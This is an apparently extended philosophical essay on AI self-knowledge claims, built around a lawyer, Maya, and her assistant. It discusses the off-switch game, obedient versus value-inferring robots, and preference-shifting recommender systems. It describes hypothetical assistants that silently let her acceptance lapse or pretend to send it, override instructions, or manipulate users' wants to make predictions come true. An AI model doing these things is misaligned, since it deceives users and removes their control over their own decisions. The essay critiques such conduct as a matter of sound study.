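| Fear: she expects to be bad at it | Yes | A trial lesson that went well |
| Habit: she lets any offer lapse if it would disrupt her routine | Yes | A post that was hers unless she turned it down |
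| Weakness of will: she decides to accept, then gives in to the thought of her salary | Yes | A chance to commit herself months ahead |
| Teaching doesn't attract her | No | None of these, though a lot of money might |

A machine could predict refusals perfectly and still often be wrong about desires. Imagine 100 lawyers who all say they want to teach. Schools offer each of them a post, and 80 refuse. Suppose that 60 of those 80 do want to teach but are afraid, stuck in a routine or weak-willed, and that the other 20 don't want to. The 20 who accept all want to. If the machine classed everyone who refused as not wanting to teach and everyone who accepted as wanting to, it would be right about only 40 of the 100. Someone who knew nothing else about the lawyers and believed them all would be right about 80. The machine would do better on other figures, but we couldn't tell from its success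 in predicting refusals which figures were realistic.

### Could Maya take the machine's word for it?

Doyle has asked what would follow if machines became very good at reading people's minds. In *Might Technology Undermine First-Person Authority?* (2024), he answers the question in his title with "No". His argument has this form:

1. It is rational to treat a source as an authority only under a certain condition.
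2. People's beliefs and other attitudes are "transparent" to them, which means that they can find out what they think by thinking about the world.
3. Because of this, someone who relies on an AI to know her own mind doesn't satisfy the condition.
4. So she can't rationally treat the AI as an authority on her own mind.

Evans noticed that belief is transparent. His example, which Neta quotes in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, was the question of whether there will be a third world war.

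One plausible version of the condition is that a source can settle a question for someone only if she doesn't still have to make up her own mind about it. Suppose the assistant tells Maya that she believes there will be a war. She will ask herself whether there will be one, and if she sees no sign of it, she will conclude that there won't. She can't keep accepting what the assistant told her, because she would have to think "I believe there will be a war, but there won't be one". On this version, the assistant's past accuracy makes no difference, which fits Doyle's claim that his conclusion holds for any technology.

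Doyle means his argument to cover desires and intentions as well as beliefs. It works well if Maya wants to teach because she thinks teaching is worthwhile, since she can then find out what she wants by thinking about teaching. It is less convincing for cravings, which can persist after someone concludes that what she craves is worthless.

Even where the argument works, it is about what Maya should believe, not what her hearers should. To find out what she wants, the assistant has to consider Maya herself, not whether teaching is worthwhile. So she might be right to ignore the assistant's verdict, and the assistant might still be right to disbelieve her.

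Parrott's account of authority could fill this gap. According to Parrott, hearers should defer to a speaker because she is expressing her authority to determine her own attitude, not because she has better evidence about it. If so, the assistant's excellent record is no reason to stop deferring to Maya, because the deference never depended on her having the better record. But this works only if she has determined what she wants, and after several refusals the assistant might doubt that she has.

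Ning Fan replied to Doyle in 2025 with *Why AI Is Not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds*, and Doyle has responded with *Don't Take Their Word for It*. Judging by the reply's title, Fan accepts Doyle's conclusion, so the two presumably disagree about the reason for it.

The reason Maya needn't defer to her assistant matters, because it affects whether a better machine could change the conclusion. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't be genuine experts, however accurate their predictions are, because expertise requires understanding. If Maya needn't defer only because her assistant doesn't understand her, she might have to defer to a future machine that did. If the reason is transparency, she would never have to. A source also probably doesn't need to understand something before we should believe it. A barometer understands nothing about the weather, but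 a sailor would be foolish to ignore one because he felt sure the day would stay fine.

A machine might also share Maya's authority by becoming part of her mind. In *Extended mentality and ascriptive authority* (2024), Winokur asks whether anyone else could match or surpass a person's authority about her own mental states if some of those states extend beyond her head. If Maya's calendar counted as part of her mind, her assistant could read her plans there as easily as she could. Winokur argues that such cases are a problem for popular accounts of authority, but that a less popular account can explain why nobody else could match hers. Most of Maya's old emails and bank statements are poor candidates for parts of her mind, since she never looks at them.

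### The right to be an exception

Doyle also thinks there is something out of place about relying on an AI to find out what is in one's own mind. In *Listening to algorithms* (2024), he compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. Doyle argues that agentialism, the view that people have authority over their attitudes because they make up their own minds, can justify this feeling.

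Philosophers of law have a stock example of the trouble with statistical evidence. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organizers sue a spectator chosen at random, with no evidence except these figures. It is 99 per cent likely that he didn't pay, but most people think the court shouldn't find against him. Yet they would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right only 95 per cent of the time, so they can't be objecting that the figures are too unreliable.

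A common explanation is that the eyewitness's evidence depends on what this particular spectator did. If he had bought a ticket, the eyewitness would probably have said so, but the figures would still have counted against him.

Maya could make the same objection if her assistant told her that 95 per cent of lawyers with her income and browsing history don't want to teach, because it would have told her this even if she did. Her own refusals seem more like the eyewitness's evidence, because they are about her. But if fear of failing would make her refuse whether or not she wanted to teach, her refusals don't depend on what she wants either. So the spectator's objection can apply even to ten years of evidence about a single person.

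Agentialism gives Maya a further reply that the spectator doesn't have. He either paid or didn't before the rodeo began, so saying in court that he paid can't make it true. But if agentialists are right, Maya can settle some of what she wants by making up her mind. She might think harder because of the 95 per cent figure, but she still has to make the decision herself.

None of this shows that the verdict is likely to be false. If the figure is right and the assistant gives the same verdict to 100 such lawyers, it will be right about roughly 95 of them. All 100 may feel entitled to be exceptions, so feeling that way is no evidence of being one. The feeling might instead reflect a right not to be judged in this way. A court that relied only on the rodeo figures might wrong even a spectator who hadn't paid. Similarly, the assistant might wrong Maya by announcing what she wants without asking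 her, even if it were right.

But the assistant could avoid this wrong by keeping its opinion to itself. Courts also have a special reason to be careful because they can fine or imprison people, while an opinion that the assistant never expresses or acts on has no such effect. A right to be an exception limits what the assistant may tell Maya more than what it may believe, unless we can wrong people merely by what we believe about them, as some philosophers think. To show that the assistant shouldn't believe its own verdict, Maya would have to argue that its evidence would have been the same if she did want to teach.

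### Hearing it from someone else

People see therapists partly because a therapist may know things about their minds that they don't. But Doyle thinks people have to reach some knowledge of themselves on their own. In *Aiding Self-Knowledge* (2019), he asks what an expert's knowledge must be like if she can't just pass it on by telling the person. He answers that it is sometimes "proleptic", or anticipatory, because it concerns attitudes the person *would* have under certain conditions.

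Suppose a therapist realizes that Maya would want to work less if she stopped comparing herself with her sister. If the therapist told her "You want to work less", Maya could truthfully deny it, because she still compares herself with her sister. The therapist has learned something important about Maya, but this discovery is no reason to disbelieve what Maya says she wants now.

The assistant should be equally careful if it predicts that Maya will eventually agree with it. Davidson reported that psychoanalysts take a patient's eventual ability to speak for a desire as evidence that it was there all along. But the expert may have anticipated a desire that the patient acquired only during the treatment.

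Taking someone else's word about one's own mind can give a person a poorer sort of self-knowledge, even when what they are told is true. Some philosophers think it is unsatisfactory to adopt a moral belief just because someone else holds it. Doyle (2019), in *Deferring to Others about One's Own Mind*, defends a similar view about attitudes that respond to reasons. He argues that to know such an attitude in the first-person way, one must also find it intelligible from one's own point of view. If Maya learned from her assistant that she wants security above all, she might believe it without seeing what is so good about security. She would lack something valuable, but the assistant could still be right.

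Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, makes the bolder claim that people's failures to know themselves are part of who they are. One example is a person who has outbursts of rage. His friends know what sets them off, but he hardly admits he has a problem. His denial and whatever he does to keep it up are as much a part of him as the rage. Similarly, a narcissist may be unable to recognize his narcissism because it protects him from feeling worthless. Razinsky concludes that an algorithm that bypassed these distortions wouldn't really know the person.

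This is a good reason to include people's denials in any account of them, but not a reason to believe the denials. The friends know both that the man is angry and that he won't admit it, and an algorithm could record both facts. Razinsky accepts that algorithms can find out things that people don't know about themselves, but denies that this amounts to knowing people better than they know themselves.

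Razinsky also discusses the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who realized at 21 that he was gay. Harari has suggested that an algorithm could have detected this when he was about 14 by tracking where he looked on the beach. Razinsky replies that coming to understand oneself as gay is part of what makes one gay, so the algorithm would have detected something different. This is a plausible account of how Harari understood himself, but his eye movements could still have been good evidence of whom he found attractive. Similarly, Maya's assistant may have good evidence of which advertisements attract her attention, but not of what teaching means to her. If she says "I want to teach" to express the kind of life she hopes for, the advertisements she ignored are weak evidence against her.

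### What would explain her mistake?

Doyle held that a hearer may reject a self-ascription only if they have grounds for some explanation of how the speaker went wrong. The assistant must therefore explain why Maya would say she wants to teach if she doesn't, and explaining her refusals isn't enough. Fear of failure can't explain why she would say this falsely, because if she is only afraid, she does want to teach.

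Suppose that for ten years, Maya has announced a new career within days of every bad week at the firm. Four times it was teaching, twice it was making furniture, and once it was running a vineyard. Each time, she stopped reading about it as soon as work improved. The assistant could reasonably suspect that she wants to get away from the firm and mistakes this for a desire to teach. This would explain what she says and when she says it. If the suspicion is right, she would lose interest in teaching after a good month at work, even if a school matched her salary, and the assistant could test this.

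Saying that lawyers often romanticize teaching would be a much weaker explanation. This may be true, but it applies equally to lawyers who become teachers and love it. The assistant would need some sign that Maya was romanticizing teaching, such as her never having thought about what teachers do after the pupils go home. Even then, she might sincerely want to teach, though teaching would disappoint her.

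The assistant doesn't need to identify the correct explanation. In Barz's example, the colleagues of Ralph, a sexist professor, can disbelieve him without knowing whether he is lying or deceiving himself, because what he says about himself is false either way. But Maya may be telling the truth and refusing out of fear, so the assistant has to compare all the explanations on which she is wrong with all those on which she is right.

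Suppose the predictor assigns a 30 per cent chance that she only wants to escape from the firm, a 25 per cent chance that she only wants to impress her friends, and a 45 per cent chance that she wants to teach but is afraid. The most likely of the three explanations is that she is right about what she wants, but the other two together make it 55 per cent likely that she is wrong. This would justify some doubt, but hardly a flat statement that she doesn't want to teach.

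A good enough record might make explanations unnecessary. If a machine had contradicted a thousand people about what they wanted and been right 950 times, it would be hard to reject its verdict about the next person merely because it couldn't explain her mistake. But to establish such a record, researchers would need to find out what the thousand people wanted without simply trusting either them or the machine, and the tests so far haven't done this.

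The assistant can therefore be confident that Maya will refuse the next post and still be unsure whether she wants to teach. It could tell her that it expects her to refuse but doesn't know why. If she replied that she always loses her nerve on the day she has to answer, the assistant would have a new explanation to test. If that explanation is correct, she has been right all along that she wants to teach.

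## When should an AI act against what a person says they want?

Suppose Maya tells her assistant to accept a teaching post. The assistant concludes that she doesn't want to teach and only wants to get away from the firm, and this time it is right. It is entitled to disbelieve her, but that alone doesn't entitle it to turn the post down for her or leave her acceptance unsent until the offer lapses.

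### The argument from autonomy

Autonomy is a person's freedom to run her life by her own decisions. The argument that the assistant must respect it goes as follows.

1. Whether to take the post is a decision about Maya's own life, and she is capable of making it.
2. A capable person has the right to make such decisions, even if they won't get her what she wants.
3. Nobody acquires that right just by finding out what she wants.
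4. So the assistant may not act against her instruction merely because it is right about her desires.

People often have good reasons to decide against their desires. Maya might take the post because she thinks she ought to do something more useful. But the right to decide also covers bad decisions. A husband may know which coat would make his wife happiest, but he still has no right to cancel her order for a different one.

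Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, distinguishes autonomous decisions from authentic ones, which fit the person's own values. A person can freely choose against her values, and someone else can force her into a choice that fits them. If the assistant turned the post down, Maya might end up with a life that suited her values better, but she wouldn't have chosen it.

An assistant can also interfere with a decision by acting too early. *The Intercepted Self*, by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, discusses assistants that anticipate people's initiatives and so intercept them. It quotes a definition according to which an assistant should act within its user's expectations and avoid surprising her. An assistant could meet this standard by quietly declining every post that Maya would have declined anyway. But when she weighed teaching against her salary in June, she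 formed a preference she hadn't had before. If the assistant had dealt with the offers before she saw them, she might never have formed that preference.

An assistant may still act on its own view of what Maya wants when she has asked it to. For example, if she tells it to order whatever she would like for lunch, she has let it decide.

It also matters how the assistant acts against her. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but that a machine's refusals can also be wrong, so people shouldn't always have to accept them. If the assistant openly refuses to send Maya's acceptance, she can send it herself. Pretending to have sent it is much harder to justify, because she would lose the post without knowing why.

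### Incapacity, emergencies and earlier instructions

The argument doesn't apply to someone who can't make the decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. According to the paper, it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because a toddler's ability to reason is limited, but this wouldn't be true of an adult with a physical disability. When a patient is unconscious, her doctors have no current decision to respect, so they look for evidence of what she would have wanted, which a patient preference predictor might provide.

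To act against what Maya says she wants, the assistant would need evidence that she can't think clearly, apart from the fact that she disagrees with it. If she asked it to resign for her while she was delirious with a fever, it could reasonably wait until she recovered. But if it treated her wish to teach as evidence that she couldn't think clearly, she would lose her right to decide whenever she contradicted it.

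Emergencies can justify interfering with a capable person. If a woman steps in front of a bus without seeing it, a bystander may pull her back without asking, because there is no time to ask and hardly anyone wants to be hit by a bus. He doesn't need a detailed theory of her desires. Once she is safe and knows about the bus, he has no right to hold her. Maya's acceptance is different because the assistant has time to ask her about it and she could resign later.

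A person may also ask someone in advance to refuse her later requests. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order her fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it will act against something she has said. The case for refusing is unusually strong because Alice herself authorized it.

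Still, people can usually withdraw such permissions. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, points out that the law lets people revise their wills and their advance directives, which are instructions about future medical care. We allow this because we accept that people's values change. A delay might be a fair compromise. The assistant could remind Alice of her reasons, wait half an hour and then order the food if she still wanted it. Refusing indefinitely would mean treating what she said last spring as binding on a capable adult today.

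### The off-switch game

A machine with no notion of people's rights might still defer to them because deferring gets them more of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues investigate when this would happen. In their game, a robot aims only to do what is best for a certain person, but it isn't sure how good its plan would be for her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

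If she always knows whether the plan is good for her, the robot never does worse by waiting, however confident it is, because she will allow good plans and stop bad ones. But the robot has to treat her response as evidence of what she wants. If it expected her to press the switch at random, waiting would have no advantage.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose Maya's assistant is considering whether to turn down the post. Compared with leaving the offer alone, this would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average:

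> 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Now suppose it asks her first, and she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. She may block a good plan or allow a bad one, so asking is worth:

> 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Asking is therefore better than acting if *e* is below 0.4. If the assistant were 95 per cent sure of its plan, acting would be worth 9 and asking 9.5 − 10*e*, so asking would be better only if *e* were below 0.05.

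| Maya's chance of error | Value of asking, assistant 60% sure (acting: 2) | Value of asking, assistant 95% sure (acting: 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 4.5 |

With these payoffs, asking Maya is better whenever she is less likely to be wrong than the assistant. As the assistant grows more confident, it has less reason to consult her, even though her judgment is as good as before.

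The assistant may also be overconfident. Suppose Maya is wrong one time in five, and the assistant is 95 per cent sure of plans that are good only 60 per cent of the time. It expects 9 from acting and 7.5 from asking, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, but they don't recommend making machines as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident agent will be ineffective.

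In their model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who errs 5 per cent of the time when the payoffs are +10 and −10 would err about 0.3 per cent of the time if both doubled. This would give an AI more reason to consult Maya about her career than about her lunch. But people choose lunch every day and seldom change careers, so they may be worse at choosing a career. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

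In this game, a robot that waits for the person's answer has to accept it, but an assistant that could weigh Maya's answer against its other evidence might ask her and then ignore her. If it were 95 per cent sure that turning down the post was best, and thought she was wrong one time in ten, her objection would lower its confidence only to about 68 per cent. It would still expect to do her more good than harm by going ahead.

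The game also counts only how things turn out for Maya, so bypassing her carries no penalty in itself. If we added a penalty of 5 for bypassing her, the assistant that was 95 per cent sure would get 4 from acting, and would do better to ask as long as she was wrong less than 55 per cent of the time. But a large enough benefit would outweigh any fixed penalty, and people who believe that Maya has a right to decide usually mean something stronger.

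### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare two robots that receive a long series of orders from someone who knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot does whatever she says. The other uses all her orders so far to estimate what she values, then does whatever would serve those values best. Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot has the right model of her and makes the best use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational.

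For example, Maya might order a ticket for a slow train because she misread the timetable, after years of choosing the fastest train on every trip. A robot that had learned her priorities could book the fast train instead. It can outperform an obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying, and once it has fully learned what she values, it follows only the orders that best serve those values. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it also takes longer to learn what she values.

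These gains depend on having the right model. In simulations, robots that left out some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Suppose Maya's assistant compares three schools only by salary and length of holidays. One school is best on both, another is worst on both, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both. Whether she likes or dislikes each feature, and however much it matters to her, the middle school is never the single best choice. If she applies there because it is the only one that needs an English teacher, the assistant will conclude that she has made a mistake. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

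Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences leaves something out. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether the model can explain each order separately. If the model often can't, the robot should keep obeying. Quine gave translators similar advice.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. Their proof assumes that people know their own values and err only in their orders, so it gives less support to an assistant that thinks Maya is wrong about what she wants.

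### Making an attribution come true

Carroll and colleagues study AI systems that can change what people want. In one example, Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. The first theory he sees is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100 to the person he has become. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will score −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If it plans at least three steps ahead, it will score higher by converting him than by leaving him alone. Making it plan fewer steps ahead would help Bob, but isn't a general solution, because clickbait, for example, is rewarded immediately.

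Influence of this kind makes a machine's accuracy a poor justification for acting against people. Suppose 100 lawyers are undecided between teaching and security. Left to themselves, 50 would come to prefer teaching and 50 security. A machine announces that all 100 prefer security, then reminds them about their pensions every morning. A year later, 90 of them do prefer security. The machine appears to have been 90 per cent accurate, but it changed what 40 of them came to want. If it had announced that they all preferred teaching and sent them job advertisements instead, it might have been just as accurate.

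By the end of the year, an ideal interpreter would also say that the 90 lawyers prefer security, so an interpretivist can't call the machine's attribution false at that point. The machine has made its own statement true, which gives it something like McGeer's "maker's knowledge", but of other people's attitudes. The interpretivist has to object instead that the attribution was false or unsupported when the machine first made it, and that its later truth doesn't justify what the machine did in the meantime.

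Researchers could find out how much of a machine's predictive accuracy comes from its own influence by comparing the people it advises with similar people it leaves alone. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, by comparison with how someone's preferences would have changed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can make this comparison directly for Maya alone, but her assistant can at least avoid counting her latest refusal as a successful prediction if it spent the previous month warning her about the salary.

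### Which Maya should an adviser serve?

Maya's wants would change even if nobody influenced her, so an assistant that tries to give her what she wants also has to decide which of her past, present and future wants count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a problem with each.

| Whose wishes count | Why this seems reasonable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | She is the one living through it | The machine gains by making her easier to please |
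| Hers at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | Any manipulation is fine if she ends up content |
| Hers at the start | The machine can't gain by changing her standards | It may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the machine | They allow for natural growth | It can't help her improve on them |
| Hers at each moment, if the machine doesn't affect how they change | This rules out influence | It may be able to do almost nothing |
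| Hers now, ignoring the future | The machine can't plan to change her | Some influence works at once |
| Those of one "correct" version of her | A well-chosen version gives good results | Someone has to choose it |
| Those of every version she might become | Each must prefer the outcome to having no machine | Often only doing nothing passes |

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why it isn't enough to follow someone's original wishes. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. With an assistant's encouragement he could become one, but he would then hate it. If the assistant counted only his original wishes, it would keep him writing poems in misery. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule is right in every case, but point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

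Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem when it affects personal AI advisers. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the person started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she values or aspires to now. He imagines an adviser that has one model of the person as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and that recommends whatever will bring the two closer together. But people's hopes may be vague, romantic or contradictory, and they change. Maya has at various times hoped to be a teacher, a furniture maker and the owner of a vineyard.

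Lang proposes that the adviser reason with her about these questions. It should point out conflicts between what she says, hopes for and does, and ask whether she is giving in to temptation or has changed her mind. It should have more authority than a flatterer, but shouldn't replace her judgement with its own. He also thinks it should be slow to accept a radical change in her aspirations unless she has a strong justification, such as an experience that transformed her outlook. This caution is reasonable for an adviser, which can keep asking questions, but would be too strict for an assistant that handles her applications. If Maya asks it to withdraw one, it may ask why, but she shouldn't need to convince it.

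### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it revised the document in October 2026 because models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values, not just their specific instructions. A new section covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone prefers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

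OpenAI also limits what a model may do with these inferences. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz 2026), OpenAI criticizes models that follow instructions only literally, but it also warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user would respond to relevant information or more time to think. If she is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it mustn't treat a prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

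This rules out the most tempting justification for turning down Maya's post, that she would refuse it herself if she thought about it properly. The assistant could mention that she has refused similar posts because of the salary, then send her acceptance if she still wanted the post. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in hard cases. Alice's request for fast food would be a better test, since she really did decide on both instructions.

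In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives a related reason for caution about overriding instructions: if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. The same could be true of deciding what is good for individuals, since one company's idea of a sensible career could affect millions of people.

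Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a broadly similar position. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and is used in its training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to meet standards that people would expect of a response but might not think to mention, and to respect their right to make informed decisions about their own lives. Maya needn't explain that her acceptance should be polite, but she decides whether to accept.

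### When people ask the machine to decide

An assistant can displace a person's judgement without disobeying her if she lets it decide for her. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who treat language models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether to risk quitting a job. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this use grew more common between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. Similar trends appeared in 140,000 prompts from 52 people who shared their own histories. These people were often unaware they used AI this way, and said they were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis.

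Fifty-two volunteers are a small group, and seeing one's questions classified as consulting an oracle might make anyone uneasy. Someone who asks a model whether to quit her job may still decide for herself. But Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined a larger sample, 1.5 million conversations with Claude, for ones that might undermine people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. The potential for this appeared to be increasing.

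The off-switch game suggests why this matters even for an assistant that always asks permission. Suppose the assistant is 60 per cent sure that turning down the post is best, and Maya would be wrong one time in ten if she judged for herself. Asking her is then worth 5. If she accepts the assistant's recommendation without judging for herself half the time, asking is worth 3.5. If she always does so, asking is worth 2, the same as not asking. The assistant would therefore do better to ask Maya what she wants before telling her what it thinks she wants.
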